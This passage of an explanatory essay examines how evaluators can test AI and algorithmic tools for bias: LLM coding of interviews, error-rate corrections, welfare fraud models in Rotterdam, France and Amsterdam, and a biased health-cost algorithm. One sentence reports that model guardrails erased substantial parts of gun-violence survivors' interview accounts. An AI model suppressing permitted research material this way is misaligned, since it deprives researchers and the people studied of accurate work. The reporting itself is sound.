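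The comparison favours iQual in one respect. iQual learned from hundreds of interviews coded by the same team whose codes then served as the right answers, so it could pick up that team's habits, whereas the language models saw four examples per code. Ashwin and colleagues reply that an evaluator needs expert coding anyway to check whether a language model is biased, and might as well use it to train a small model. This argument is good when the study is large and the codebook is settled, but weaker when the evaluator can afford to have 200 interviews coded and not 600.

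The models in this test date from 2023 and are much less capable than current ones. Ashwin and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 that lists the newer Llama 3 among its keywords and reaches the same conclusion, though they changed their description of training a separate model from "probably preferable" to "may be preferable".

### Correcting the count at two sites

An invented example shows how such errors distort an evaluation and how to repair the damage. A programme runs at two sites, and 20 per cent of participants at each describe an unfavourable result. At both sites the tool catches 90 per cent of these interviews. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the favourable interviews at the first site and 20 per cent at the second, perhaps because people there speak more guardedly. The share it reports at each site is

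first site: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

second site: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.34

The programme appears to have failed half as many people again at the second site, although the results were equally good.

If the evaluator knows the tool's detection rate and false-alarm rate at each site, they can work backwards to the true share:

true share = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

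For the first site this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.17 / 0.85, or 20 per cent. For the second it gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.14 / 0.70, also 20 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula fails if the two rates are equal, because the tool's flags then carry no information.

To estimate the rates, the evaluator draws a random sample of interviews from each site and has people code them without seeing the tool's flags. In a sample of 500 interviews from the second site, the coders would find about 100 unfavourable ones, of which the tool had flagged 90, and 400 favourable ones, of which it had flagged 80.

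Each site needs its own sample. If the evaluator combined the two samples and used the average false-alarm rate of 12.5 per cent for both sites, the corrected figures would be about 12 per cent for the first site and 28 per cent for the second. The false gap between the sites would grow from 12 percentage points to more than 15. Any group of speakers for whom the tool's errors might differ, such as refugees and hosts, also needs its own sample.

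The correction also adds uncertainty. If the tool has coded thousands of interviews at each site and people have coded 500, the corrected figure for the first site has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The margin is 3.5 points using only the coders' verdicts on the 500 interviews, so using the tool makes the estimate more precise. At the second site, the corrected figure has a margin of nearly 5 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the tool and report the hand count.

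A different calculation gives a more precise estimate from the same sample. Of the 170 sampled interviews that the tool flagged at the second site, the coders judged 90, or about 53 per cent, unfavourable. Of the 330 it did not flag, they judged 10, or 3 per cent, unfavourable. The tool flagged 34 per cent of all interviews at the site, so the estimated unfavourable share is 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03, which is again 20 per cent. The margin of error falls to about 2.8 points.

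Neither method requires anyone to understand how the tool works. Both recover the share of interviews that the human coders would have marked as unfavourable, so the result cannot be better than the coders' judgement.

### Results with newer models

Marston and colleagues come closest to repeating the refugee test with recent models. In April 2026 they tested 46 configurations of 20 models. Each had to identify the main unmet need, such as food, medical treatment or physical safety, in each of 150 accounts of life in a refugee camp. Two experienced coders had already coded the same accounts, and a lead researcher had settled the 5.3 per cent of cases on which they disagreed.

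They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Thirty-two of the 46 configurations reached 0.80, the conventional threshold for reliable coding, and the best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.92. Letting a model reason before it answered raised agreement considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 without reasoning and 0.84 with it, so an evaluator who switches reasoning off to save money can't rely on a score measured with it on.

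Models with high overall scores still had specific weaknesses. Marston and colleagues tested 14 of the reliable models on 19 accounts in which the main problem was discrimination. Six of the models coded fewer than 80 per cent of these correctly, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which had an overall alpha of 0.88. The six tended to code the service that someone had been denied, so they coded an account of clinic staff turning a family away as a need for medical treatment. An agency that acted on this coding might pay for another clinic whose staff would turn the same family away. Thirteen of the 14 models also made a disproportionate number of errors about physical safety, which people often describe indirectly, sometimes because it is risky to be explicit.

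Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the accounts in English from the researchers' outlines, because the team thought it unethical to use real refugees' interviews to test AI. Real interviews contain dialects, translation errors and distress that these accounts may lack, and we can't tell from invented speakers whether a model would treat real refugees and hosts alike. The study is a preprint from KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that itself offers AI coding, although the human coders worked separately from the people who wrote the prompts.

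Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, drew a more favourable conclusion from real texts. They took one yes-or-no coding task, such as whether a text concerns taxes, from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models each coded 100 texts per task from the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' average fell to 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44.

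People and models also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person's codes and sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third person's codes about 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed, and 66 per cent of the time when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that coding quality gives little reason to prefer attentive people to recent models.

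This does not contradict what Ashwin and colleagues found, because two coders can have the same rate of agreement but make very different errors. Suppose that a second human coder and a tool each agree with the first coder on 90 per cent of 1,000 interviews, 200 of which are with women. The second coder's 100 disagreements are spread evenly, so 20 of them are in interviews with women. The tool's 100 disagreements are all in interviews with women, so it codes half of those interviews differently from the first coder.

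The human benchmark was also low. Nakamura and colleagues coded without training, practice or discussion so that they would know no more than the models did. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. A model that matches these untrained coders might still fall short of the sociologists in Cox's Bazar.

Other comparisons suggest that how well models code relative to people depends a good deal on the material. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) had experts rate codes that people and six open models had devised for the same sentences. The models generally got higher ratings on easy sentences, and the people did better on complex ones. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three models on coding Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey, and warns that models and human coders could give very different pictures of the answers. *Can Large Language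 Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites work in which models came close to human accuracy on open survey questions, and other work in which they consistently did worse than people at identifying how a text frames an issue.

Long interviews about painful experiences may be the hardest material for AI to code. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models devise codes for interviews, averaging about 11,500 words, with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Across 118 experiments, the models found on average 71 per cent of the human coders' main themes, but only 10 per cent of the models' codes matched anything the human coders had found. A program judged the matches, and some of the unmatched codes may have been new ideas rather than mistakes.

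Zhu and colleagues also found that the models' guardrails, meant to prevent harmful output, erased substantial parts of the men's accounts. In an evaluation of a violence-prevention programme, the missing parts could be the most important. Larger models might do better, but to protect the interviews, Zhu and colleagues chose models they could run on the university's own servers. Other evaluators with confidential material may face the same restriction.

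### Why agreement is not proof of the right values

If a tool agrees with the human coders about every group of speakers, the evaluator can say that it applies roughly the coders' standard to interviews of this kind. That may not be the intended standard, because coders can share a blind spot. If they all work for the agency that runs a job programme, they may all treat "the staff were very kind" as a favourable result, even when the speaker never found work. A tool that copies them will make the same mistake and still score well on agreement.

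Comparing several models with one another does not solve this. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models whose training texts overlap can agree on a shared bias, and treats their agreement as evidence of reliability, not accuracy. A model can also reach the right code for the wrong reason. In Marston and colleagues' test, when an account mentioned children, some models coded it as a need for education, whatever the speaker was worried about. This error would go unnoticed in a sample where most parents were worried about schools.

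Human coders also disagree, so the tool has no single standard to match. When Nakamura and colleagues coded whether political speech was emotive, they agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons, and their alpha was slightly below zero. Even a high rate of simple agreement can mislead when a category is rare. On one such task, they agreed 90 per cent of the time, but their alpha was only 0.37.

Clearer instructions help coders agree. For a task with an alpha of about 0.27, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three people rose to 0.64. Agreement with most recent models also rose, though two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. But an evaluator can also raise agreement by making a category cruder. If "unfavourable" meant any interview that contains the word "waste", every coder would agree perfectly,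 but the evaluator would learn little about the programme from the count. Nakamura and colleagues recognise this tension between rules that are easy to repeat and rules that capture what the researcher means.

They suggest reporting a range when some texts have no clear answer. Suppose that 15 per cent of interviews are clearly unfavourable, 73 per cent clearly favourable, and 12 per cent could reasonably go either way. The unfavourable share is then between 15 and 27 per cent, depending on how one reads the doubtful interviews. To find those interviews without having people read every one, the evaluator can run several models and look at where they disagree, then have people check a random sample in case the models agree on some doubtful interviews. If two programmes' ranges overlap heavily, the interviews can't show which did better, even if the tool's figures look precise.

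The coders' standard needs a different check. The evaluator can compare it with the standard the programme's funders and participants agreed on, or ask some of the people interviewed whether the codes reflect what they meant. A participant might explain that "it was fine" was a polite way of saying the course was useless, which neither the coders nor the tool could have detected.

### What professional guidance lets an evaluator verify

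Jacob warns evaluators about four pitfalls, and some are easier than others to turn into a test.

Jacob calls the first the illusion of infallibility. People expect software to be exact, as a spreadsheet is, but a model that predicts which pupils will drop out might be wrong 15 per cent of the time. Language models also confidently invent references. Jacob asks evaluators to report a tool's accuracy and examine whom its errors affect. A hand-coded sample can show both if the evaluator reports error rates by group as well as overall.

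The second pitfall is opacity. With language models, Jacob worries more that two evaluators who ask for a summary of the same report can get different ones. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the request, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Marston and colleagues had each model code every account seven times. Their reliable models gave the same answer each time, including the six that were poor at recognising discrimination.

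Jacob calls the third pitfall distortion of reality. One of his examples is the job programme judged by six-month employment. In another, a language model summarises an evaluation of a programme for Indigenous communities and leaves out the history and relationships that explain the programme's results. Comparing flags with human codes would not reveal this omission, because both could rest on the same narrow criteria. Somebody has to read a sample of the original documents and list what the summaries omit, and people from the communities are best placed to notice.

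The last pitfall is the fairness blindspot, where a tool reproduces existing inequalities. Jacob cites a 2021 study by Mashhadi and colleagues, which found that algorithms counting park visitors from social-media images systematically undercounted children and people who were not white. A city that relied on such counts could conclude that a playground had too few visitors to justify its upkeep. An evaluator can test for this pitfall by treating each group as a separate site in the two-site calculation.

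Jacob notes that many professional evaluation associations have ethical guidelines but have not yet given specific guidance on AI. *Aiding Evaluator Ethical Decision Making About How and When to Use AI* (Mason, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) offers a six-step framework, AIDEM, for deciding whether and how to use an AI tool, and illustrates it with a real case. A procedure like this can lead an evaluator to settle the standard and budget for hand coding before choosing a tool, and a client can check whether the evaluator followed it. But an evaluator could follow all six steps carefully and still choose a tool that flags too many interviews at one site, a problem that only a test on that site's interviews would reveal.

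The UN Evaluation Group, a network of the evaluation offices of UN bodies, published its *Ethical Principles for Harnessing AI in United Nations Evaluations* in 2025. Outsiders can hold an agency to such principles, but the principles provide evidence about a tool only when someone measures the tool against them. For example, an evaluation office that has committed to fairness could publish its tool's detection and false-alarm rates for each site and interview language.

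## Audits of welfare scoring models whose code was released

Evaluators can learn what a tool does by comparing its flags with human coding, without seeing how it works. In three European cases, outsiders could also examine how the tool worked. Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave journalists the models they had built to select welfare cases for investigation, and France's family-benefits agency published the code of its risk score. If understanding a model's mechanism were enough to know its values, an auditor should have been able to establish them in these cases.

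### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, originally developed by the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated likelihood of breaking the benefit rules. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

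*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also handed over the list of inputs, its own evaluations, its data scientists' handbook and, when a court case seemed possible, the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts turned out to contain the training records, without names or postcodes. The results of the investigations were missing. Lighthouse Reports analysed the material with the magazine WIRED.

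The model takes 315 inputs about each person, from age and neighbourhood to the number of emails exchanged with the city. Fifty-four of them are caseworkers' subjective judgements. Each record passes through 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

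An essay by the builder of a public interface to the model, *rotterdam risk scores*, follows a hypothetical person through one real tree. The person had a child before the age of 17.5 and has lived at their address for less than 4,550 days. After a few more questions, the tree gives them 0.0066. Models of this kind usually convert the total, F, into a score with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

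If F starts at zero, this one tree raises the score from 0.500 to 0.502. If all 500 trees added the same amount, F would be 3.3 and the score would be 0.96. Each tree has little effect on the score, so an auditor learns little about which traits the model penalises by reading the trees one at a time.

The same trait can also affect different people's scores in opposite ways. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, explains that a question about gender can send men and women down separate branches, each with different follow-up questions. Being male may then raise one person's score and lower another's.

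Access to the model's code revealed one fault that outsiders might never have thought to test for. The model recorded any comment in a caseworker's general observations field as 1 and an empty field as 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a comment that they showed a strong desire to. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their comments would be used in the risk score.

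### Changing one input for everyone

Lighthouse Reports ran a paired-case test on the whole dataset to find out which traits raised the score. For gender, the team made two copies of the records, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They did the same for the other inputs. They also compared the scores of groups in the original data, such as men and women. Like the city, they counted the top 10 per cent of scores as high-risk.

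Age had the largest effect. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk. About 20 inputs concerned language, and changing them all from good Dutch to poor Dutch made people 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk. Financial problems also raised the score.

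The result for parents shows why the team needed both comparisons. Real parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the team turned everyone into a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from traits that often accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship. A test that changed only the number of children would have made the model look nearly neutral. Combinations of traits had much larger effects. The model was more than five times as likely to rate someone high-risk with a migrant mother's profile as with a single Dutch man's.

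Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The team repeated the tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results.

The training data helped to explain the effect of age. They covered 12,707 people, but only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. The model had learned its most influential pattern partly from those 52 people. Neither the 500 trees nor the paired-case tests could have revealed this, so an agency has reason to ask a vendor for the training data as well as the model.

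### What Rotterdam's model could and could not reveal

The city's internal evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. In a random sample of recipients, about 21 per cent had broken some rule. If the improvement held for that population, about 32 of every 100 people selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the accuracy curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is somewhat harsh if the 50 per cent figure is right, but the gain was small for a tool with such intrusive consequences. The training records also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, so even a correct prediction did not mean that someone had cheated.

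Lighthouse Reports could not determine whether the higher scores were justified. To do so, it needed to compare how often investigators had found violations among women and men with the same score, or among good and poor speakers of Dutch with the same score. The city withheld those results on privacy grounds. Even with them, the comparison would have been imperfect, because the city had chosen some of the people in the training data through anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as one into single men in one neighbourhood. The records therefore partly reflected where investigators had looked.

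Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, stressed in Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) that human consultants assessed everyone the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits.

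The city's public description was less reliable than its answers to the journalists. In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register, Rotterdam states that the model did not process information such as nationality, age or health status. Yet age was the most important input in the version that Lighthouse Reports tested, and *rotterdam risk scores* lists the number of days with physical and with psychological problems among the inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, and the entry does not specify which version it describes. Rotterdam does acknowledge in the entry that an investigation could not rule out bias. The city has also given up developing a replacement.

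### The French family-benefits score

In France, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net at first obtained only old versions of the algorithm that the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which serves 13.8 million households, uses to select households for checks. CNAF had refused the group's request for the algorithm, arguing that publication would undermine its work against fraud. The group's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, recounts in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that the commission on access to public documents then decided CNAF only had to release superseded versions. In 2023, CNAF sent the 2011 and 2014 versions but blacked out some criteria that it still used. The group ran simulations on the code and found that a household's score rose as it accumulated signs of hardship.

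On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model it had just begun to use. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*, the model looks for households at risk of being overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Anyone can therefore see that it targets overpayments and leaves out families who receive too little.

The published model does not use nationality, sex or exact address. But Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that a household's score rises if it receives the RSA (a minimum income) or the *prime d'activité* (a supplement for low-paid workers). CNAF says this is because these payments depend on income that recipients declare every three months, which creates more opportunities for error. It also considered using disability benefits, but found that they were too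 weakly linked to actual overpayments.

That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because CNAF has not released the training data. The extra errors might come from the frequent declarations, or partly from years of closer checks on the same households. The score prompted less than 1 per cent of CNAF's 31.5 million checks in 2024, but those it prompted fell heavily on poor households. CNAF statistics in Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* show that RSA recipients made up 13 per cent of claimants that year, when the previous model was in use, but received 51 per cent of these checks. They were therefore about seven times as likely as other claimants to face one.

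La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined them in January 2026. Their evidence includes an internal study from 2025 in which the agency recognised the score's discriminatory effects, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, told the court in an unpublished opinion that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed established (quoted in Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*). In a statement published on 20 January 2026 by Solidaires (2026), a trade-union federation, the coalition said that written arguments would close that month and that it expected a public hearing in the spring.

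The case was still pending in February, when La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out in a filing that the plaintiffs were contesting a decision from 2024. CNAF was using its 2018 model when it made that decision. The group had requested that model's code in late January but had not yet received it. The new code may help future claimants, but it cannot show why the older model flagged anyone.

### Amsterdam's readable model

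Amsterdam began designing a fraud-detection tool, Smart Check, in 2019. The tool was to take over a caseworker's first task, deciding which welfare applications should go to the investigations department. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid another scandal like the national childcare benefits affair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project in detail.

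The city chose an explainable boosting machine because people can read how it arrives at a score. Like Rotterdam's model, it learns through many small corrections, but it keeps a separate running total for each feature. The result is one curve per feature, which gives a contribution for every value the feature can take. With Smart Check's 15 features, the simplest version of such a model computes

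F = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where b is a starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for the first feature and f₁ is the curve for that feature. It then converts F into a score with the same formula as before. Some explainable boosting machines also include terms for pairs of features, which remain fairly easy to plot.

In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.3. Her earlier benefits add 0.4, her assets subtract 0.2, the number of addresses on her file adds 0.5, and the other 12 features together subtract 0.1. The total, F, is 0.3, which gives her a score of 0.57, just above Smart Check's threshold of 0.56. If the addresses had added only 0.1, her score would have been 0.48 and her application would have passed. A caseworker could explain this to her, but nobody could work out a similar explanation by reading the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model.

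The model's features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A model trained on so many problem cases will tend to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, which makes the threshold of 0.56 hard to interpret. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would mean that the city considered a false alarm about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case.

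### The recipients' objections

Amsterdam presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but its main objections remained. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

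No bias test could have answered the council's argument about proportion, because even a perfectly unbiased model would have scored all the applicants whose claims were in order. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to approve, but this argument did not depend on emotion.

### From the first test to the pilot

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. According to figures obtained by Lighthouse Reports, this share was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch nationals, so it was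 about 30 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants. On a different measure of fairness, the model looked biased against Dutch nationals, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

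To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, which means that they made some past cases count for more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. A common way to set the weights is

weight = number of cases expected if group and result were unrelated / actual number of cases

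In an invented example of 1,000 cases, 600 involve Western applicants and 400 involve non-Western applicants, with 240 cases in each group deserving investigation. Overall, 48 per cent of cases deserve investigation, so if nationality made no difference, there would be 288 such cases in the Western group and 192 in the non-Western group. Each case that deserves investigation therefore gets a weight of 288/240, or 1.2, in the Western group and 192/240, or 0.8, in the non-Western group. Once the remaining cases are also weighted, 48 per cent of the weighted cases in each group deserve investigation, and a model trained on them should be less likely to associate signs of a foreign background with a problem.

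The method requires each past applicant's nationality during training, although the finished model never uses it. The method also balances only the groups that the developers choose, and only in the data they have. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups such as migrant women.

In tests, the reweighted model gave Western and non-Western nationals nearly the same share of wrongful flags, and it appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, but the city had not looked at parents. The city then ran a live pilot in which the model processed nearly 1,600 applications and its flags could lead to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it ran from April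 to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreign ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

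The city's entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still reflects the earlier tests. In the entry, which it last updated in September 2025, the city claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The entry marks the tool as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results. The claims may have been fair when the city first made them, but someone relying on the register today would get the wrong idea of how the model performed.

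### Did verification fail in Amsterdam?

Amsterdam consulted experts, chose a readable model, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found, yet its tests did not predict what the model would do three months or a year later. One could conclude from this that careful verification doesn't work. De Zwart thinks the tests gave officials false confidence in a bad idea.

One could also conclude that the process worked. The city treated the pilot as part of the testing, measured wrongful flags by group, and stopped when the results were bad. De Koning said the team could not "definitely" claim that the model was not discriminating. Requiring that certainty is right for an agency that wants to rule out unintended values, because the agency has to show that the tool is fair.

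The second conclusion seems to me closer to the truth, but it credits the pilot and not the tests before it.

The bias had disappeared from one batch of applications after a correction aimed at it, which is weak evidence that it would be absent from the next batch. The pilot also exposed real applicants to investigations triggered by wrongful flags. It could reveal unfairness only between groups that somebody compared. Lighthouse Reports, not the city, found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

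Chance may explain part of the reversal. In an invented example, half of the 1,600 applicants are women, and the model wrongly flags 137 of them and 112 of the 800 men. Women are then wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often than men, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a model with no bias between men and women could fairly easily produce that gap. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which would have helped to settle the question but would also have led to more wrongful investigations.

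The model's readable design contributed little to any of these findings. Staff could look up how much each feature added to a score, but gender and nationality were not among the features, so this could not show how errors would be distributed between men and women or between Dutch and foreign applicants. The city learned that by checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes in each group, which it could have done even with a model as hard to interpret as Rotterdam's. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports could run the model as often as it liked but had no results in which to count mistakes.

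It remains unclear why the bias reversed, though reading the curves might still help to explain it. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low for real applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the groups that the model wrongly flagged had changed.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Because of that bias, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision difficult. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, largely agreed and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Neither the pilot's result nor the finding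 about caseworkers surprised Van der Vliet, since the Participation Council had always said the existing system discriminated.

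## Checking flags against what later proved true

Amsterdam learned how its model treated different groups by re-examining applications the model had flagged and counting the mistakes. An operator can check any tool, however opaque, by finding out what was true of the people it scored. The result depends on which people the operator checks and which facts it collects about them.

### A model that predicted cost in place of illness

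Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use commercial models to identify the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Patients flagged by this model got help, so its errors did most harm to sick people it failed to flag.

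The study used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The model calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so a score did not mean the same thing for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension among Black patients. These measurements strengthen the finding because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

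The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

When Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs instead of illness, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The developers had trained the model to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, that Black patients have less trust in the health system,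 and that doctors may treat them differently. A model that predicted these costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicted | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
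|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, although a hospital could have defended any of these targets and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

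The hospital's model therefore predicted costs accurately but did not serve the value it was supposed to serve. It would have passed a check of predicted against actual costs, even with separate figures for each race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had a measure of illness, which was closer to the programme's purpose. They needed only the scores and the medical records to find it, though knowing the model's target helped them explain and repair it.

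A benefits agency whose model predicts payment errors could make a similar comparison by taking households with equal scores from two groups and checking how often each group was underpaid. A large difference would show that one group suffered more hardship than the other at the same score. Underpayment would still be a proxy, like the count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used, so the agency would have to argue that underpayment was closer to what it cared about.

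### Outcomes known only for flagged cases

Obermeyer and colleagues had health records for every patient, including those the hospital never put forward, but a benefits agency usually learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Employers have it too, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

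Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find errors in 210 of them. The agency knows that 21 per cent of its flags were right, but not how many errors the tool missed. To find out, it checks a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 unflagged claims and finds errors in 25, or 5 per cent. If the same share of all unflagged claims are wrong, the tool missed 450 errors. It caught

210 / (210 + 450) ≈ 0.32

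or about 32 per cent of them. All these figures are invented. Chance in the sample leaves the 5 per cent uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the tool's true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 43 per cent.

Another agency might also find errors in 21 per cent of its flagged claims, but find them in 100 of the 500 unflagged claims it checks. It would have missed about 1,800 errors and caught only 10 per cent of the total. Its flagged claims would contain errors hardly more often than claims chosen at random, whereas the first agency's would contain them about three times as often. Both agencies have the same success rate among flagged claims, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a tool works.

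Random checks also help when an agency retrains its model on the results of its own investigations, because they cover kinds of claim that the model never flags. As with clean tests, the agency needs a large enough sample from each group it wants to compare.

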